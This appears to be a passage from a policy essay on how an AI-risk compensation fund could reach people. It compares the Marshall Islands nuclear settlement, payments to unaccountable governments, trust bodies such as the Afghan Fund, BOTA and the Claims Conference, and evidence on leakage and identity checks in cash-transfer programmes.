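On 26 November 2025 the government began using this fund to pay every citizen living in the country. The first quarterly payment, by cheque or bank deposit, was $201.92. About 33,000 people were on the payment list, which had grown to 40,000 by March 2026. The fund still provided only $6.6 million a quarter, so each payment fell to about $160. Johnson reported in *Enra bump up* that the World Bank added enough money in May to bring the payment back to $200.

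RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* reports that the government wants the payment to help with the cost of living and slow emigration. The government does not present it as compensation for the tests. Santens calls the trust fund the "financial descendant" of a bargain in which the United States pays for its past nuclear tests and continuing missile tests on the islands, but adds that Marshallese lawmakers chose to spend the income this way. His account seems about right. The United States supplied much of the money, but eligibility does not depend on exposure to the tests. A Bikinian who moved to Hawaii because her atoll is unsafe gets nothing, while a child born in the capital in 2020 gets a full share.

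The payment may not last in its present form. It costs about $30 million a year, which the Lowy Institute puts at more than 8% of the country's economic output. The IMF (2025) lists replacing it among the government's priorities. At $800 a year, a resident would need about 47 years to receive as much as the Tribunal had paid the average award holder by 2004.

### How the three routes compare

| Test | National government | Bikini's council | Individuals |
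|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | No measured loss to theft; weak investment returns left the fund $110 million short | Unknown; $59 million fell to $100,000 in just over five years | No measured loss to theft; Tribunal running costs were about a tenth of payments to individuals; the universal payment is too new to judge |
| Legitimacy | Voters approved the settlement as part of a larger treaty | Most of an elected council wanted control, but Bikinians later protested | Thornburgh and colleagues approved the Tribunal's procedures; Washington disputed some awards |
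| Feasibility | One agreement covered everyone | Easy to pay, but the money could not restore the atoll | The Tribunal made awards to 1,917 people in 13 years; the universal payment reached about 33,000 in its first round |
| Representation | The government ended lawsuits by about 5,000 people | Bikinians had an elected council but could not see its accounts | Claimants had a free advocate; the universal payment excludes citizens abroad |

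On the available evidence, paying individuals worked best, mainly because people knew what they were due and could tell when it had not arrived. But the size of the fund mattered more than who was paid, because no choice of payee could have closed the gap between the fund and the awards. Even if the Tribunal had overvalued all the property tenfold, which goes further than the criticism of its rents, its corrected awards would still have come to more than $320 million, over twice the $150 million that the United States had put in.

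Conditions in the Marshall Islands were unusually favourable for compensation. The country has about 42,000 people, few enough for a single office to keep a list of them. Paying everyone exposed to AI risk would mean reaching about 8 billion. Under the Compact, one payer, the United States, accepted responsibility for the damage, and it still wants military access to the islands. AI developers are competing companies in more than one country, and most of the people they endanger have nothing comparable to offer them.

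The tests had also been over for 28 years when the settlement took effect. The Tribunal could consult medical records and survey contaminated land, whereas a fund for AI risk would have to pay people before anyone knew what harm, if any, was coming. But no payment in 1986 could have made the tests safer. Compensation for AI risk would be due while developers were still deciding what to build, so its cost might make them more careful. The Marshall Islands settlement provides no evidence either way about that effect.

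## Who can claim for people whose government does not answer to them?

Marshall Islanders could at least vote on the treaty that ended their lawsuits. Most people exposed to AI risk have less control over what their governments sign. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74% of humanity, about 6 billion people, lived under autocracy at the end of 2025. The estimate uses ratings by scholars and country experts for V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg.

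About 28% of humanity lives in closed autocracies, where people cannot choose their rulers in multiparty elections. Another 46% lives in electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections but do not count as democracies because the voting is not free and fair enough or speech and association are too restricted. Azerbaijan is a clear example of an electoral autocracy. President Ilham Aliyev succeeded his father in 2003 and won a fifth term in 2024 with an official 92% of the vote.

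The 74% figure probably overstates how many people have a government they cannot remove or effectively hold to account. India makes up nearly a quarter of the 6 billion, and in 2024 its voters took away the governing party's majority in parliament. Without India, the total is still about 4.5 billion, more than half of the people an AI fund would have to pay.

### When may a government take her money?

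If the compensation for the risk to her life belongs to the girl in Azerbaijan, her government can receive it only as her agent. The argument against paying an unaccountable government has four steps:

1. A company has paid the girl only when the money reaches her or someone entitled to receive it for her.
2. Someone is entitled to receive it for her if she has authorised them, or if she or a person acting for her can make them account for the money and replace them if they misuse it.
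3. An unaccountable government meets neither condition.
4. Paying that government therefore does not settle the company's debt to her.

The second step has to allow for control as well as consent, because young children cannot authorise anyone to act for them. A guardian may hold a child's money because a court can demand accounts from the guardian and dismiss them, but nobody in Azerbaijan has that power over the president.

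I think the conclusion is slightly too strong. Under article 1342-2 of the French Civil Code, a payment to someone who had no authority to receive it counts if the creditor later approves it or has benefited from it. A payment to a creditor who lacks legal capacity, such as a young child, counts only if she benefited from it. The same rule would work for governments. If a company pays Baku $50 for the girl, and she gets a $20 vaccine she would not otherwise have had, the company still owes her $30. The company would also have to prove she got the vaccine.

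Elections do not fully solve the problem either, as the Herero and Nama dispute with Namibia's elected government showed.

### Oil and the rights of whoever holds power

The philosopher Leif Wenar makes a similar argument about natural resources. In *Blood Oil* (2016), he starts from two human rights treaties that most states have joined, which declare that peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth. If a country's oil belongs to its people, its government can sell it only on their behalf. They have not authorised the sale unless they can at least find out about it, discuss it and object without serious danger. Wenar concludes that companies buying oil from a dictator are buying stolen goods.

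His test requires less than democracy, and a monarchy that tolerated criticism might pass it. But the girl's case is stronger than the case about oil, because her compensation belongs to her alone. A people owns its oil jointly, so a majority could perhaps decide to spend the proceeds on a stadium.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge describes in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) how international rules reward people for seizing power. People who buy goods from a gang that robbed a warehouse do not become the legal owners, but foreigners who buy a country's oil from a gang that overthrew its government do. The gang can also borrow money that later governments must repay. Pogge calls these powers the international resource privilege and the international borrowing privilege. He argues that they encourage coups and help rulers pay the soldiers who keep them in power.

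Sending risk compensation to whoever rules a country would create a third privilege of this kind. At $50 a person, Azerbaijan's government would collect about $500 million a year, and a general who overthrew it would collect the same amount the next year.

### The case for paying the government anyway

Defenders of the present rules reply that each country needs a single representative. If foreigners could ignore any government they considered illegitimate, nobody would know whose signature on a treaty counted, and people under dictators might also lose trade and disaster relief. In 1923 William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, arbitrated a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica over the acts of Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917. Taft held that Tinoco's regime had been a real government because it controlled the country, so its successors could not disown everything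 it had done.

But he also rejected the Royal Bank of Canada's claim for repayment of money it had given Tinoco shortly before he fled, because the bank had known that the money was for his personal use. So even a leading case for treating whoever holds power as the government does not protect a payer who knows that the ruler will pocket the money. The need for one representative is a good reason to let Baku negotiate, but not to let it hold the money.

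#### Who decides that a government is unaccountable?

Outsiders may judge a government by their own interests. SIGAR (2024), the American watchdog for spending in Afghanistan, describes two cases in which the United States chose who would control a foreign country's money. In 2019 the United States certified the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó to control certain Venezuelan government accounts in New York, although he never controlled the country. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, it froze about $7 billion of Afghan central bank reserves. It later divided the money without giving Afghan voters a say, setting half aside for the benefit of Afghans and keeping the other half frozen while families of 9/11 victims and other plaintiffs tried to claim it in American courts. A judge ruled against the plaintiffs in 2023, and several groups appealed.

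AI developers would have an even clearer conflict of interest if they could keep any compensation they refused to pay a dictator. A fund could remove that conflict by requiring developers to pay the full amount first, so that the judgment of whether a government answers to its people affected only where the money went. The fund could also use democracy ratings from a body with no stake in the result, such as V-Dem.

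Democracy ratings are too uncertain to decide on their own who can claim for a country's people. Nord and colleagues count 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that they might belong on the other side. Two of these, Indonesia and Mexico, together have more than 400 million people.

#### Governments that serve people they do not answer to

Unaccountable governments also run hospitals, schools and vaccination programmes. In Azerbaijan, according to official figures, the poverty rate fell from 49% in 2001 to about 5% in the mid-2010s, as the government spent oil money on wages, pensions and roads. Yet in 2017 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, traced $2.9 billion that it said the country's elite had moved through four British-registered companies between 2012 and 2014. Some of the money went to European politicians. The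 president's office rejected the allegations.

A payment to the government in Baku might therefore help the girl, and the French rule would give the company credit for that, but she does not control the payment. If the government spends the money on a clinic in her village this year and a palace next year, she cannot insist on another clinic.

### Does going around a government do harm?

Donors have faced this question in Afghanistan. In December 2021 they moved $280 million from a frozen $1.5 billion World Bank trust fund to UN agencies for food and health care. Laurel Miller, a former American envoy, objected, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Donors Back $280 Mln Transfer for Afghan Food, Health*. She wanted to use the fund to stop the collapse of state institutions, whose workers had gone unpaid for months. One risk the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists for its aid in 2026 and 2027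 is that donors may seem to relieve the Taliban of its responsibilities.

The best-known evidence points against the Danish worry that a government neglects its duties more when donors pay someone else. In a 2010 study in *The Lancet*, Chunling Lu and colleagues compared health spending across developing countries and found that governments cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14 for every dollar of health aid they received. Aid to non-governmental groups was associated with higher government spending. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid later found that the first result disappeared when they removed outliers and estimated data, so it is not secure, but it still gives no support to the Danish worry.

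Bypassing a government does not seem to make people think less of it either. Audrey Sacks, using surveys from African countries, found that people who saw donors and charities as providing services were, if anything, more willing to accept their government's right to tax them. In an experiment in Bangladesh, Simone Dietrich, Minhaj Mahmud and Matthew Winters found that telling people the United States had paid for a network of health clinics did not lower their confidence in their own authorities.

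These studies mostly measure attitudes, while Miller worried about whether ministries could still function. Charities can weaken a health ministry by offering its nurses better pay. Sending cash to villagers avoids that harm because it does not require hiring the nurses, but it does not help keep clinics open.

#### Paying oil money to citizens

Proposals to give oil revenue directly to citizens face the same objection. In 2003 the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian suggested this for Nigeria, where they thought the government had wasted most of the money. Todd Moss and colleagues at the Center for Global Development, an American research group, later added that the government should tax some of it back. Someone who receives $100 and pays $20 in tax knows how much the government took, and so has more reason to ask how officials spent it.

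An experiment by the political scientist Laura Paler supports this. She led some residents of an Indonesian district to think of the local budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The first group was more willing to monitor how officials spent it.

Iran comes closest to a national test. In December 2010 its government raised the price of fuel and began paying nearly every citizen about $45 a month. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no general sign that the payments made people work less. The payments neither crippled the state nor made it answer to its people, and V-Dem still classes Iran as an autocracy. The government rarely raised the payment, so inflation destroyed most of its value over the following decade.

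Iran's government made the payments itself, so the case is little evidence of what happens when money comes from abroad and never passes through a government. It does suggest that $50 a year is unlikely to reform Azerbaijan, but the reason to pay the girl directly is that the money is hers.

### The Fund for the Afghan People

If neither a person nor her government can collect compensation, somebody else has to hold it. Since September 2022, the Fund for the Afghan People, a foundation in Geneva, has held the $3.5 billion that the United States set aside from Afghanistan's reserves.

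According to SIGAR, the US State Department chose two Afghan economists to authorise the transfer, and both became trustees. Anwar ul-Haq Ahady is a former central bank governor and finance minister. Shah Mehrabi teaches in Maryland and still sits on the central bank's governing council. The other two trustees are an American and a Swiss official. Tom West, then the US envoy for Afghanistan, admitted that the selection was "not an open and democratic process". SIGAR also found that the State Department had not known that one of the economists had been dismissed from an earlier job for allegedly misrepresenting his credentials.

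Every payment needs a unanimous vote, so any trustee, including the American one, can block it. The board chooses future trustees, except that the US government fills its own seat. Only the board can dismiss a trustee, and only for cause. Afghans have no part in these decisions. The board agreed at its first meeting to set up an Afghan Advisory Committee, according to the US Treasury's *Readout of Fund for the Afghan People Board Meeting* (2022). The Afghan Fund's website now marks the selection of the committee's members as cancelled.

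By September 2023 the foundation had paid nothing for the benefit of Afghans. The US Treasury told SIGAR that no payments would begin until the foundation had controls to keep money from the Taliban and others under sanctions. The board held its ninth meeting in June 2025 and planned another for that autumn (Afghan Fund (2025)), but did not meet again until June 2026. It did not approve its policy for making payments until that meeting, according to the Afghan Fund (2026).

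The August statement announces no payments. It puts the foundation's assets at $4.11 billion at the end of 2025, up $170 million (about 4%) in a year. That is roughly what safe investments would have earned, so the foundation is unlikely to have paid out much, if anything, in 2025.

Ahady told SIGAR that the board had been less active than it expected but had protected the assets. Protecting them was an achievement, because three senior Taliban leaders under sanctions held the top posts at the central bank. Central bank reserves exist to support a currency and pay for imports. Nobody intended to share this money out, and the long-term plan is to return what is unused to the bank. But $4.11 billion is about $95 for every Afghan, and a family that went hungry in the winter of 2021 has yet to see any benefit.

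Under this arrangement, the foundation can easily do nothing, because a single trustee can block a payment, no trustee can force one, and there is no deadline to start paying. A fund for AI risk with the same rules could lose nothing to theft and still never pay the people it was meant to compensate.

### The BOTA Foundation

Kazakhstan is a closer comparison for Azerbaijan, since both are oil-rich former Soviet republics with long-serving rulers. In the 1990s an American businessman, James Giffen, allegedly channelled payments from oil companies to Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, and a former prime minister. Switzerland froze $84 million. Kazakhstan's government said the money was its property. Returning it to the treasury would have given control of it to officials whom American investigators had named as recipients of the bribes.

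*Achieving Development Impact with an Inclusive Asset-Return Model* (Balasubramanian and Pacheco, 2015) lists four ways the negotiators could return the money: through the state budget, through the budget with safeguards such as joint audits, through a separate fund within the budget, or through non-governmental groups. In 2007 the United States, Switzerland and Kazakhstan agreed to use a non-governmental group. No Kazakh charity could handle such a large sum or resist a government that wanted to shut it down, so they created a new one, the BOTA Foundation.

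The foundation's charter named five Kazakh trustees who had no ties to the government, and the American and Swiss governments appointed one each. The World Bank supervised the foundation, and IREX, an American non-profit, managed it. The board, the World Bank and all three governments had to approve each instalment of the money. The poor families the foundation served had no vote. Kazakhstan's government could not spend the money, but it could have delayed an instalment by withholding approval.

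With interest, the foundation had about $115 million. According to IREX's *The BOTA Foundation* (2015), the foundation reached more than 208,000 people between 2009 and 2014. Most belonged to 95,000 poor households that received cash on conditions such as sending a young child to pre-school. The foundation also awarded 841 scholarships and funded 632 projects by local groups.

IREX was reporting on its own work, but the cash payments were also evaluated independently. *The impact of the BOTA foundation's conditional cash transfer programme* (O'Brien, 2016) describes a trial that randomly chose 54 groups of villages to receive the payments and 54 to wait. After a year, 84% of eligible children in the villages receiving payments had attended pre-school, against 70% in the villages still waiting. The payments were about $24 a month for each child, less than 4% of what a typical household consumed,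 and they produced no detectable increase in consumption. Families kept the same state benefits, so the government does not seem to have used BOTA as an excuse to cut them.

A direct programme can miss people. In the same villages, only 48% of the households that researchers knew to be eligible had enrolled, though an unconditional payment to everyone should reach a larger share.

In 2013 BOTA discovered that its own staff in one region had invented 153 households and stolen about $194,000. It took the worst offenders to court and recovered all of the money within a year. The theft came to less than 0.2% of its funds, though that counts only the theft it detected. Supervision was expensive. BOTA spent $11.21 for every dollar it handed out in 2009, mostly because it was just starting, and still spent 46 cents per dollar in 2014. At the 2014 rate, an AI fund would need $73 to give the girl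 $50.

BOTA's trustees wanted to continue after the original money ran out. The three governments would not support the plan, and the foundation closed at the end of 2014.

### The Claims Conference

A body can also negotiate for people without being a government or being appointed by one. In September 1951 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, said his government was ready to discuss compensation with representatives of Israel and of Jews elsewhere. The next month 23 Jewish organisations met in New York and formed the Conference on Jewish Material Claims Against Germany, usually called the Claims Conference.

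The Claims Conference negotiated alongside Israel, which also claimed compensation, and both signed agreements with West Germany in Luxembourg in September 1952. West Germany promised Israel 3 billion marks, mostly in goods, and promised the Claims Conference 450 million marks (about $107 million) to help survivors outside Israel. It also agreed to pass laws to compensate individuals. The Claims Conference has kept negotiating since then and estimates that Germany has paid survivors more than $90 billion. Most of this money never belonged to the Claims Conference. Germany paid many survivors pensions directly, so the organization that presented their claims did not have to receive the money itself.

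Survivors never elected the Claims Conference. Its member organisations appoint its board and can replace their own representatives. Two large survivors' organisations joined only in the late 1980s. A survivor who disliked a settlement could complain to a member organisation if she belonged to one, but she could not dismiss the negotiators.

This mattered most when the Claims Conference became a property owner. After Germany reunified, the Conference claimed Jewish property in the former East Germany that no heir had applied for by the deadline at the end of 1992. Heirs who came forward later accused it of keeping their inheritance, and it set up a fund to pay some of them. Its staff also stole from survivors' funds by approving thousands of false applications, at a cost of $57 million. Managers had received an anonymous warning in 2001 but did not uncover the scheme until 2009.

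Holocaust survivors living under unaccountable governments waited longest for compensation. West German law largely excluded survivors in the Soviet bloc, and many received no regular payments until the Claims Conference negotiated a fund for eastern Europe in 1998. Many others had died by then, more than fifty years after the war.

The Claims Conference had advantages that nobody seeking compensation for AI risk has now. West Germany wanted to restore its reputation, and the Conference's member organisations already had offices and members in many countries. No similar network exists for people exposed to AI, and there would be little reason to believe a group that simply announced it spoke for eight billion people.

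| Body | Who chose its leaders | Who could dismiss them or stop the money | What people received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan Fund | The State Department chose two Afghans; the United States and Switzerland each sent an official | The board can dismiss a trustee; any trustee can block a payment | No announced payments by August 2026, from assets of $4.11 billion |
| BOTA Foundation | A charter agreed by three governments and the World Bank named five Kazakhs; two governments appointed one trustee each | Any of the three governments could hold up an instalment | Cash, scholarships and services for 208,000 people, from about $115 million |
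| Claims Conference | Its member organisations | Its member organisations | More than $90 billion from Germany, much of it paid directly |

In all three, the people who were owed the money, or were supposed to benefit from it, could not dismiss those in charge. BOTA did much better than the Afghan Fund partly because it had a deadline for spending its money, trustees who lived in the country, and outside evaluators. It also had a government willing to cooperate, which the Taliban may never be.

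A trustee for AI compensation could give recipients more control than any of these bodies did. An independent court might remove a trustee if, say, 1,000 recipients petitioned and proved misconduct. Afghans or Azerbaijanis abroad could elect some of the trustees, although exiles often have different interests from people who stayed. The fund's rules could also divide the money equally among individuals if the trustees failed to agree on a plan within two years.

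### Three rules for unaccountable governments

#### Pay people directly unless there is a reason not to

If people are paid directly everywhere, nobody has to declare Azerbaijan an autocracy before paying the girl. A government's accountability has to be judged only if it asks to receive the money instead, and the government then has to show that it answers to its people. This would give outsiders fewer chances to favour their allies.

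For the girl, this would mean money in an account that her mother or another guardian could use. Azerbaijan's government could still block the payment. Since 2014 it has required foreign donors to get official permission before giving grants to local groups, and it could apply similar controls to a compensation fund. The treaty creating the fund would have to oblige governments to allow the payments. Some governments would sign because their citizens would be angry to miss out on money that people in neighbouring countries were getting.

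#### Pay through the state only under audit

Some governments will insist on handling the money, and a few may be better at delivering it than any foreign fund. Nigeria offers a possible model. In 2017 Switzerland agreed to return about $321 million that the family of the former dictator Sani Abacha had hidden abroad. Nigeria's government passed it on in small cash payments to poor households under World Bank supervision, and Nigerian civic groups visited villages to check that people were paid.

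An AI fund could release each instalment only after outside auditors had confirmed that the last one had reached people. If Baku collected $50 for the girl but could account for only $30 reaching her, the fund would send her the other $20 and deduct it from the next instalment. The government must not choose the auditors, and they must be free to question her family. They must also do the work, which the oversight committee of Congo's fund for war victims did not.

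Azerbaijan might not accept this. It was once a model member of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets standards for publishing oil and mining revenue, but left in 2017 after the initiative suspended it over restrictions on civic groups. Its state oil fund still publishes audited accounts. They show how much money goes into the national budget, but a villager cannot use them to find out whether any of it reached her.

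#### Hold the money in trust when nobody can deliver it

Wenar proposes something similar for oil. If a country keeps buying oil from a regime that fails his test, its trading partners could tax the goods they import from it and hold the proceeds in trust for the people whose oil it was, until they had a government that met his minimum conditions. An AI compensation fund could pay people, including those who had left the country, as soon as it had a safe way to reach them, even if the government had not changed.

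If Azerbaijan's government blocked all payments for 20 years, the girl's share would grow to about $1,490, assuming $50 a year and 4% interest. She could collect it at a consulate if she moved to Georgia.

But a trust is a particularly bad way to compensate someone for AI risk. The Afghan reserves will still be useful to Afghans if they are returned in 2040, whereas the girl will get nothing for the risk she carried if an AI catastrophe kills her before the trust can pay. The fund should therefore treat a trust as a last resort and keep trying other routes, such as refugee agencies, relatives abroad or the kind of independent foundation that Kazakhstan accepted.

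## How much of an AI compensation fund would reach people by each route?

A dollar in a compensation fund can fail to reach the girl in two ways. The fund can spend it on staff, bank fees and audits, or somebody can steal it. If *a* is the share that goes on running costs and *l* is leakage from what remains, the share delivered is:

*d* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *l*)

Kazakhstan's BOTA Foundation spent 46 cents on running costs in 2014 for every dollar it handed out, so *a*, the share spent on running costs, was 0.46 ÷ 1.46, or 32%. Detected theft by its staff came to less than 0.2% of its money, so *d*, the share that reached people, was about 68%. When money passes through several offices, the shares that each one passes on multiply, so if three offices each lose 10%, 73% of the money gets through.

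Coverage, *c*, is the share of people entitled to money who receive any. BOTA's *d* was fairly high, but its *c* was only 48% in the villages studied. A government that paid every citizen after its officials had taken half the money would have a *d* of 50% and a *c* of 100%. Multiplying *d* by *c* would hide this difference. A fund that pays everyone half of what they are owed and a fund that pays half the people in full both score 50%, but the second leaves four billion people with nothing.

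Identity checks can improve *d* while making *c* worse. Suppose 5% of the names on a register are fake, and a fingerprint check removes all of them but also wrongly rejects 3% of the real people. Leakage falls from 5% to zero, but 246 million people go unpaid.

### Money sent through governments

The best-known measurement of leakage from a government programme comes from Uganda. In the early 1990s the central government sent primary schools a grant for each pupil, through district offices, to pay for books, chalk and other supplies. Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, compared what the government sent with what 250 schools recorded receiving between 1991 and 1995. On average, schools received 13% of the money, and in a typical year 73% of them received less than 5% of their grant.

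The government's accounts would not have shown this, because the treasury released nearly all the money and districts recorded receiving it. Local officials and politicians then diverted it, apparently spending much of it on allowances, political activities and rewards for supporters. Some could have gone to other public services, which would not count as leakage, but Reinikka and Svensson found no evidence of higher spending on them. Schools in better-off areas lost less, probably because parents there could find out what the schools were owed and complain.

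Similar surveys found that 57% of the money for schools went missing in Tanzania and 49% in Ghana, although the Ghanaian figure relies on people's memories. In Zambia, grants that gave every school a fixed amount mostly arrived, but only about a quarter of the money that district officials could allocate as they chose reached schools. A flat AI payment would resemble the fixed grants, provided people knew the amount. Most Ugandan parents and teachers had not known that their grant existed.

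#### Why did leakage fall in Uganda?

Reinikka and Svensson found in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* that by 2001 schools were receiving 82% of their grants on average, up from 24% in 1995. The government had begun publishing its monthly transfers in newspapers, and schools closer to a newspaper seller gained more. A replication, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirmed that the campaign reduced the diversion of grants but did not confirm that pupils learned more as a result.

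Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, argues that newspapers get too much credit for the improvement. Over the same period, Uganda stopped bundling the grant with other money and paid it into separate district accounts. It also abolished primary school fees, which made parents aware that the government was now supposed to pay, and accepted aid from donors who insisted on monitoring. Reinikka and Svensson once attributed nearly 75% of the improvement to the information campaign, but dropped that estimate from later versions. Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with its assumptions.

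Hubbard also notes that the grant had roughly quadrupled in value, so the amount diverted fell by only 12% after inflation. This makes the reforms look less effective against corruption, but recipients care about the share that reaches them, and that share did rise.

The Ugandan figures are useful for judging payments that pass through local offices to recipients who do not know what they are due, but of little use for judging payments from a treasury straight into people's accounts. An AI fund that published its transfers without also separating the accounts and auditing them would probably see a smaller improvement than Uganda did. Without any of these measures, results as bad as those of the early 1990s are still possible. In Congo, at most 14% of the war reparations the government had received from Uganda reached individual victims.

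#### Money that leaves the country

Leaders can also take money before it reaches a district office. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) looked for signs of this in 22 countries that depended heavily on World Bank aid, by comparing the dates of aid payments with changes in the bank deposits that people and companies from those countries held abroad. When a country received aid worth 1% of its economic output, these deposits rose by 3.4% in the same quarter in havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, but did not rise in less secretive countries such as Germany and Sweden.

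Deposits in havens averaged 2.2% of output, so a 3.4% rise was worth about 0.075% of output, or 7.5% of the aid. This share was about 15% in the seven countries most dependent on aid and about 4% across a wider group of 46 countries, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Andersen and colleagues could not see who owned the deposits, so some might have belonged to contractors moving honest earnings abroad. They think theft is a more likely explanation, partly because deposits rose less when local contractors did more of the work. However, 7.5% is too low as an estimate of total leakage because it leaves out money that officials spent at home and accounts they held through shell companies in other countries.

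Payments for AI risk would be large relative to the economy mainly in poor countries. Where output per person is below $610, as in Burundi, a payment of $12.20 per person would exceed 2% of output, roughly the level of aid in the 22 countries. In Azerbaijan it would be well under 1%. But World Bank aid is supervised. Earlier research estimated that 15% of oil revenue leaked to havens in countries with weak political institutions, and Andersen and colleagues think donors' monitoring may explain why less aid leaks. If governments were entitled to compensation and nobody monitored it, it might leak at a rate closer to that of oil revenue.

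### Money sent to communities

Village leaders may favour their own families, but evidence from Indonesia suggests that this need not do much harm. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, surveyed 3,998 households in 400 villages. Officials such as hamlet heads, and their relatives, were more likely than equally well-off neighbours to benefit from three existing programmes, by 3 percentage points for cheap rice, 5 for cash and 8 for health insurance. Teachers, religious leaders and others with informal influence were less likely than their neighbours to benefit.

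The researchers also ran an experiment with a new cash programme. In half the villages, the government chose recipients in the usual way, using data on households' assets. In the other half, villagers met to rank households by poverty, though some meetings were open only to local leaders. Officials and their relatives gained no advantage under any method.

Even in health insurance, favouritism shifted only a small share of the benefits. Officials and their relatives were at most 15% of the population, and 42% of households had the insurance, so their advantage of 8 percentage points moved about 3% of the benefits to them. They were also only 9% richer than everyone else. Alatas and colleagues calculate that ending the favouritism would improve welfare by about 0.5%, while better data on who was poor would improve it by more than 20 times as much.

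This evidence is of limited use for AI risk because the study measures who was chosen, not whether any money went missing. A fund that paid everyone would not have to choose recipients, but it would still have to distribute the money. In an earlier version of the study, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) reported that favouritism arose at that stage, after the lists had been drawn up. A headman's restraint in recommending people for insurance also does not show what he would do with $12,000 in the village account.

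Another Indonesian experiment, Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), did measure missing money. It compared the official costs of more than 600 village road projects with engineers' estimates of the actual costs. In villages facing the usual 4% chance of a government audit, roughly 28% of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain cut this by eight percentage points. Getting more villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average.

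Training may not help much either. In eastern Congo, aid workers spent several years teaching villages to run projects through elected committees. Researchers later gave $1,000 both to villages that had taken part and to others that had not. *Social Engineering in the Tropics* (CDEP, Columbia University, 2014) found that the earlier programme had no detectable effect on how villages managed the cash. A fund that paid villages should therefore budget for outside audits. Olken's 28% is a reasonable starting point for small building projects, but it comes from a country with a working audit agency, and construction bills can be padded in ways that a cash payment cannot.

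### Money sent to people

Paying people individually still involves officials if they run the payment system. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) measured how much biometric cards reduced theft from wages and pensions in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state introduced the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. The researchers asked about 8,000 households what they had received and compared their answers with what the government said it had paid them.

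Leakage fell from roughly 31% to 18% for wages and from about 6% to 3% for pensions. The workers' time savings alone were worth as much as the system cost, according to an earlier version of the study, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014).

The pension figures are a better guide to a flat AI payment than the wage figures. A pensioner knows her monthly sum and notices when part of it is missing, whereas an official can claim wages for days that nobody worked. But Andhra Pradesh was an unusually capable state, and VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* cautions that other states may struggle to copy a project that had so much political support from Andhra Pradesh's leaders. The experiment also compared two versions of a government programme, so it cannot show how much a foreign fund would lose by paying people without the government's help.

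#### Checks that lock people out

Stricter identity checks have done more damage. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examined tougher biometric requirements in India's largest social protection programme, which supplies subsidised food. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 million and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point during the reforms.

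In the state of Jharkhand, officials also cancelled the ration cards of supposedly fictitious households. The researchers found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, according to The Wire.

The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected that Muralidharan and colleagues had made the reforms sound better than they were. According to Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, they called the result "pain without gain" because the later drop in theft was short-lived. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their account. Both sides agree that households lost food, which matters more for an AI fund than their dispute. In a review of biometric payments in India, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend safeguards against exclusion, including a way to pay people when the machine is offline.

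An AI fund could make up missed payments later with little harm to anyone, because a family that misses $12.20 usually will not go hungry, as it might if it missed a month's rice.

### A fund of $100 billion

A $100 billion fund shared equally among 8.2 billion people would come to about $12.20 each. If the money goes through governments and they lose 20% of it to running costs and leakage, about $9.76 reaches each person. Direct payment delivers more only if its costs and losses are less than about $2.44 per person.

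The 20% is an assumption, since nobody has measured what governments would lose on such a payment. The table shows how the limit on the costs and losses of direct payment changes as the assumed government loss rises from the 7.5% that Andersen and colleagues traced to havens to the 87% that Ugandan schools did not receive.

| Lost on the government route | $10 billion fund ($1.22 each) | $100 billion fund ($12.20 each) | $1 trillion fund ($121.95 each) |
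|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | $0.09 | $0.91 | $9.15 |
| 20% | $0.24 | $2.44 | $24.39 |
| 50% | $0.61 | $6.10 | $60.98 |
| 87% | $1.06 | $10.61 | $106.10 |

Direct payment looks better when a government loses some of the money it distributes, but the size of the fund matters at least as much. Alaska spends about $16 per recipient on running its dividend. At that cost, administration would use up all of a $100 billion fund, while direct payments from a $1 trillion fund would still get more money to people than a government that lost 20%. The company in the Windfall Clause's example owes $488 billion, or about $60 per person worldwide, which falls between these two cases.

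Theft leaves a direct scheme less to spend on running costs. If thieves take 5% of what the scheme sends out, a $100 billion fund can spend only about $1.93 per person and still deliver as much as a government that loses 20%. That might cover an automatic transfer to someone already on a reliable register, but not a visit to a village.

#### Adding coverage

These limits assume that both routes reach everybody. Suppose direct payment costs $2 per person and loses nothing to theft, but reaches only 80% of people, about the share of adults who have an account. It would deliver $10.20 each to 6.56 billion people, a total of $66.9 billion. A government route that lost 20% and reached everyone would deliver $80 billion. Direct payment has the better *d*, at 84%, but it would have to reach about 96% of people to deliver more in total. If governments lost half the money, it would need to reach only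 60%.

The total exaggerates the advantage of governments, though. About $20 billion remains in the direct fund for the 1.64 billion people not yet found, whereas money that officials steal is usually gone. Governments would not reach everyone either, and if they distributed the money as Uganda's districts once did, most people would get almost nothing.

### Should a fund save up small payments?

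A fund can cut its costs by paying less often. Suppose enrolling someone costs $10 and each payment costs $1. Over ten years, a fund with $12.20 a year for each person would deliver about $102 by paying every year, or about $111 by paying once at the end. With $1.22 a year, enrollment and yearly payments would cost $20, more than the person's whole $12.20 share. A single payment at the end would deliver about $1.20.

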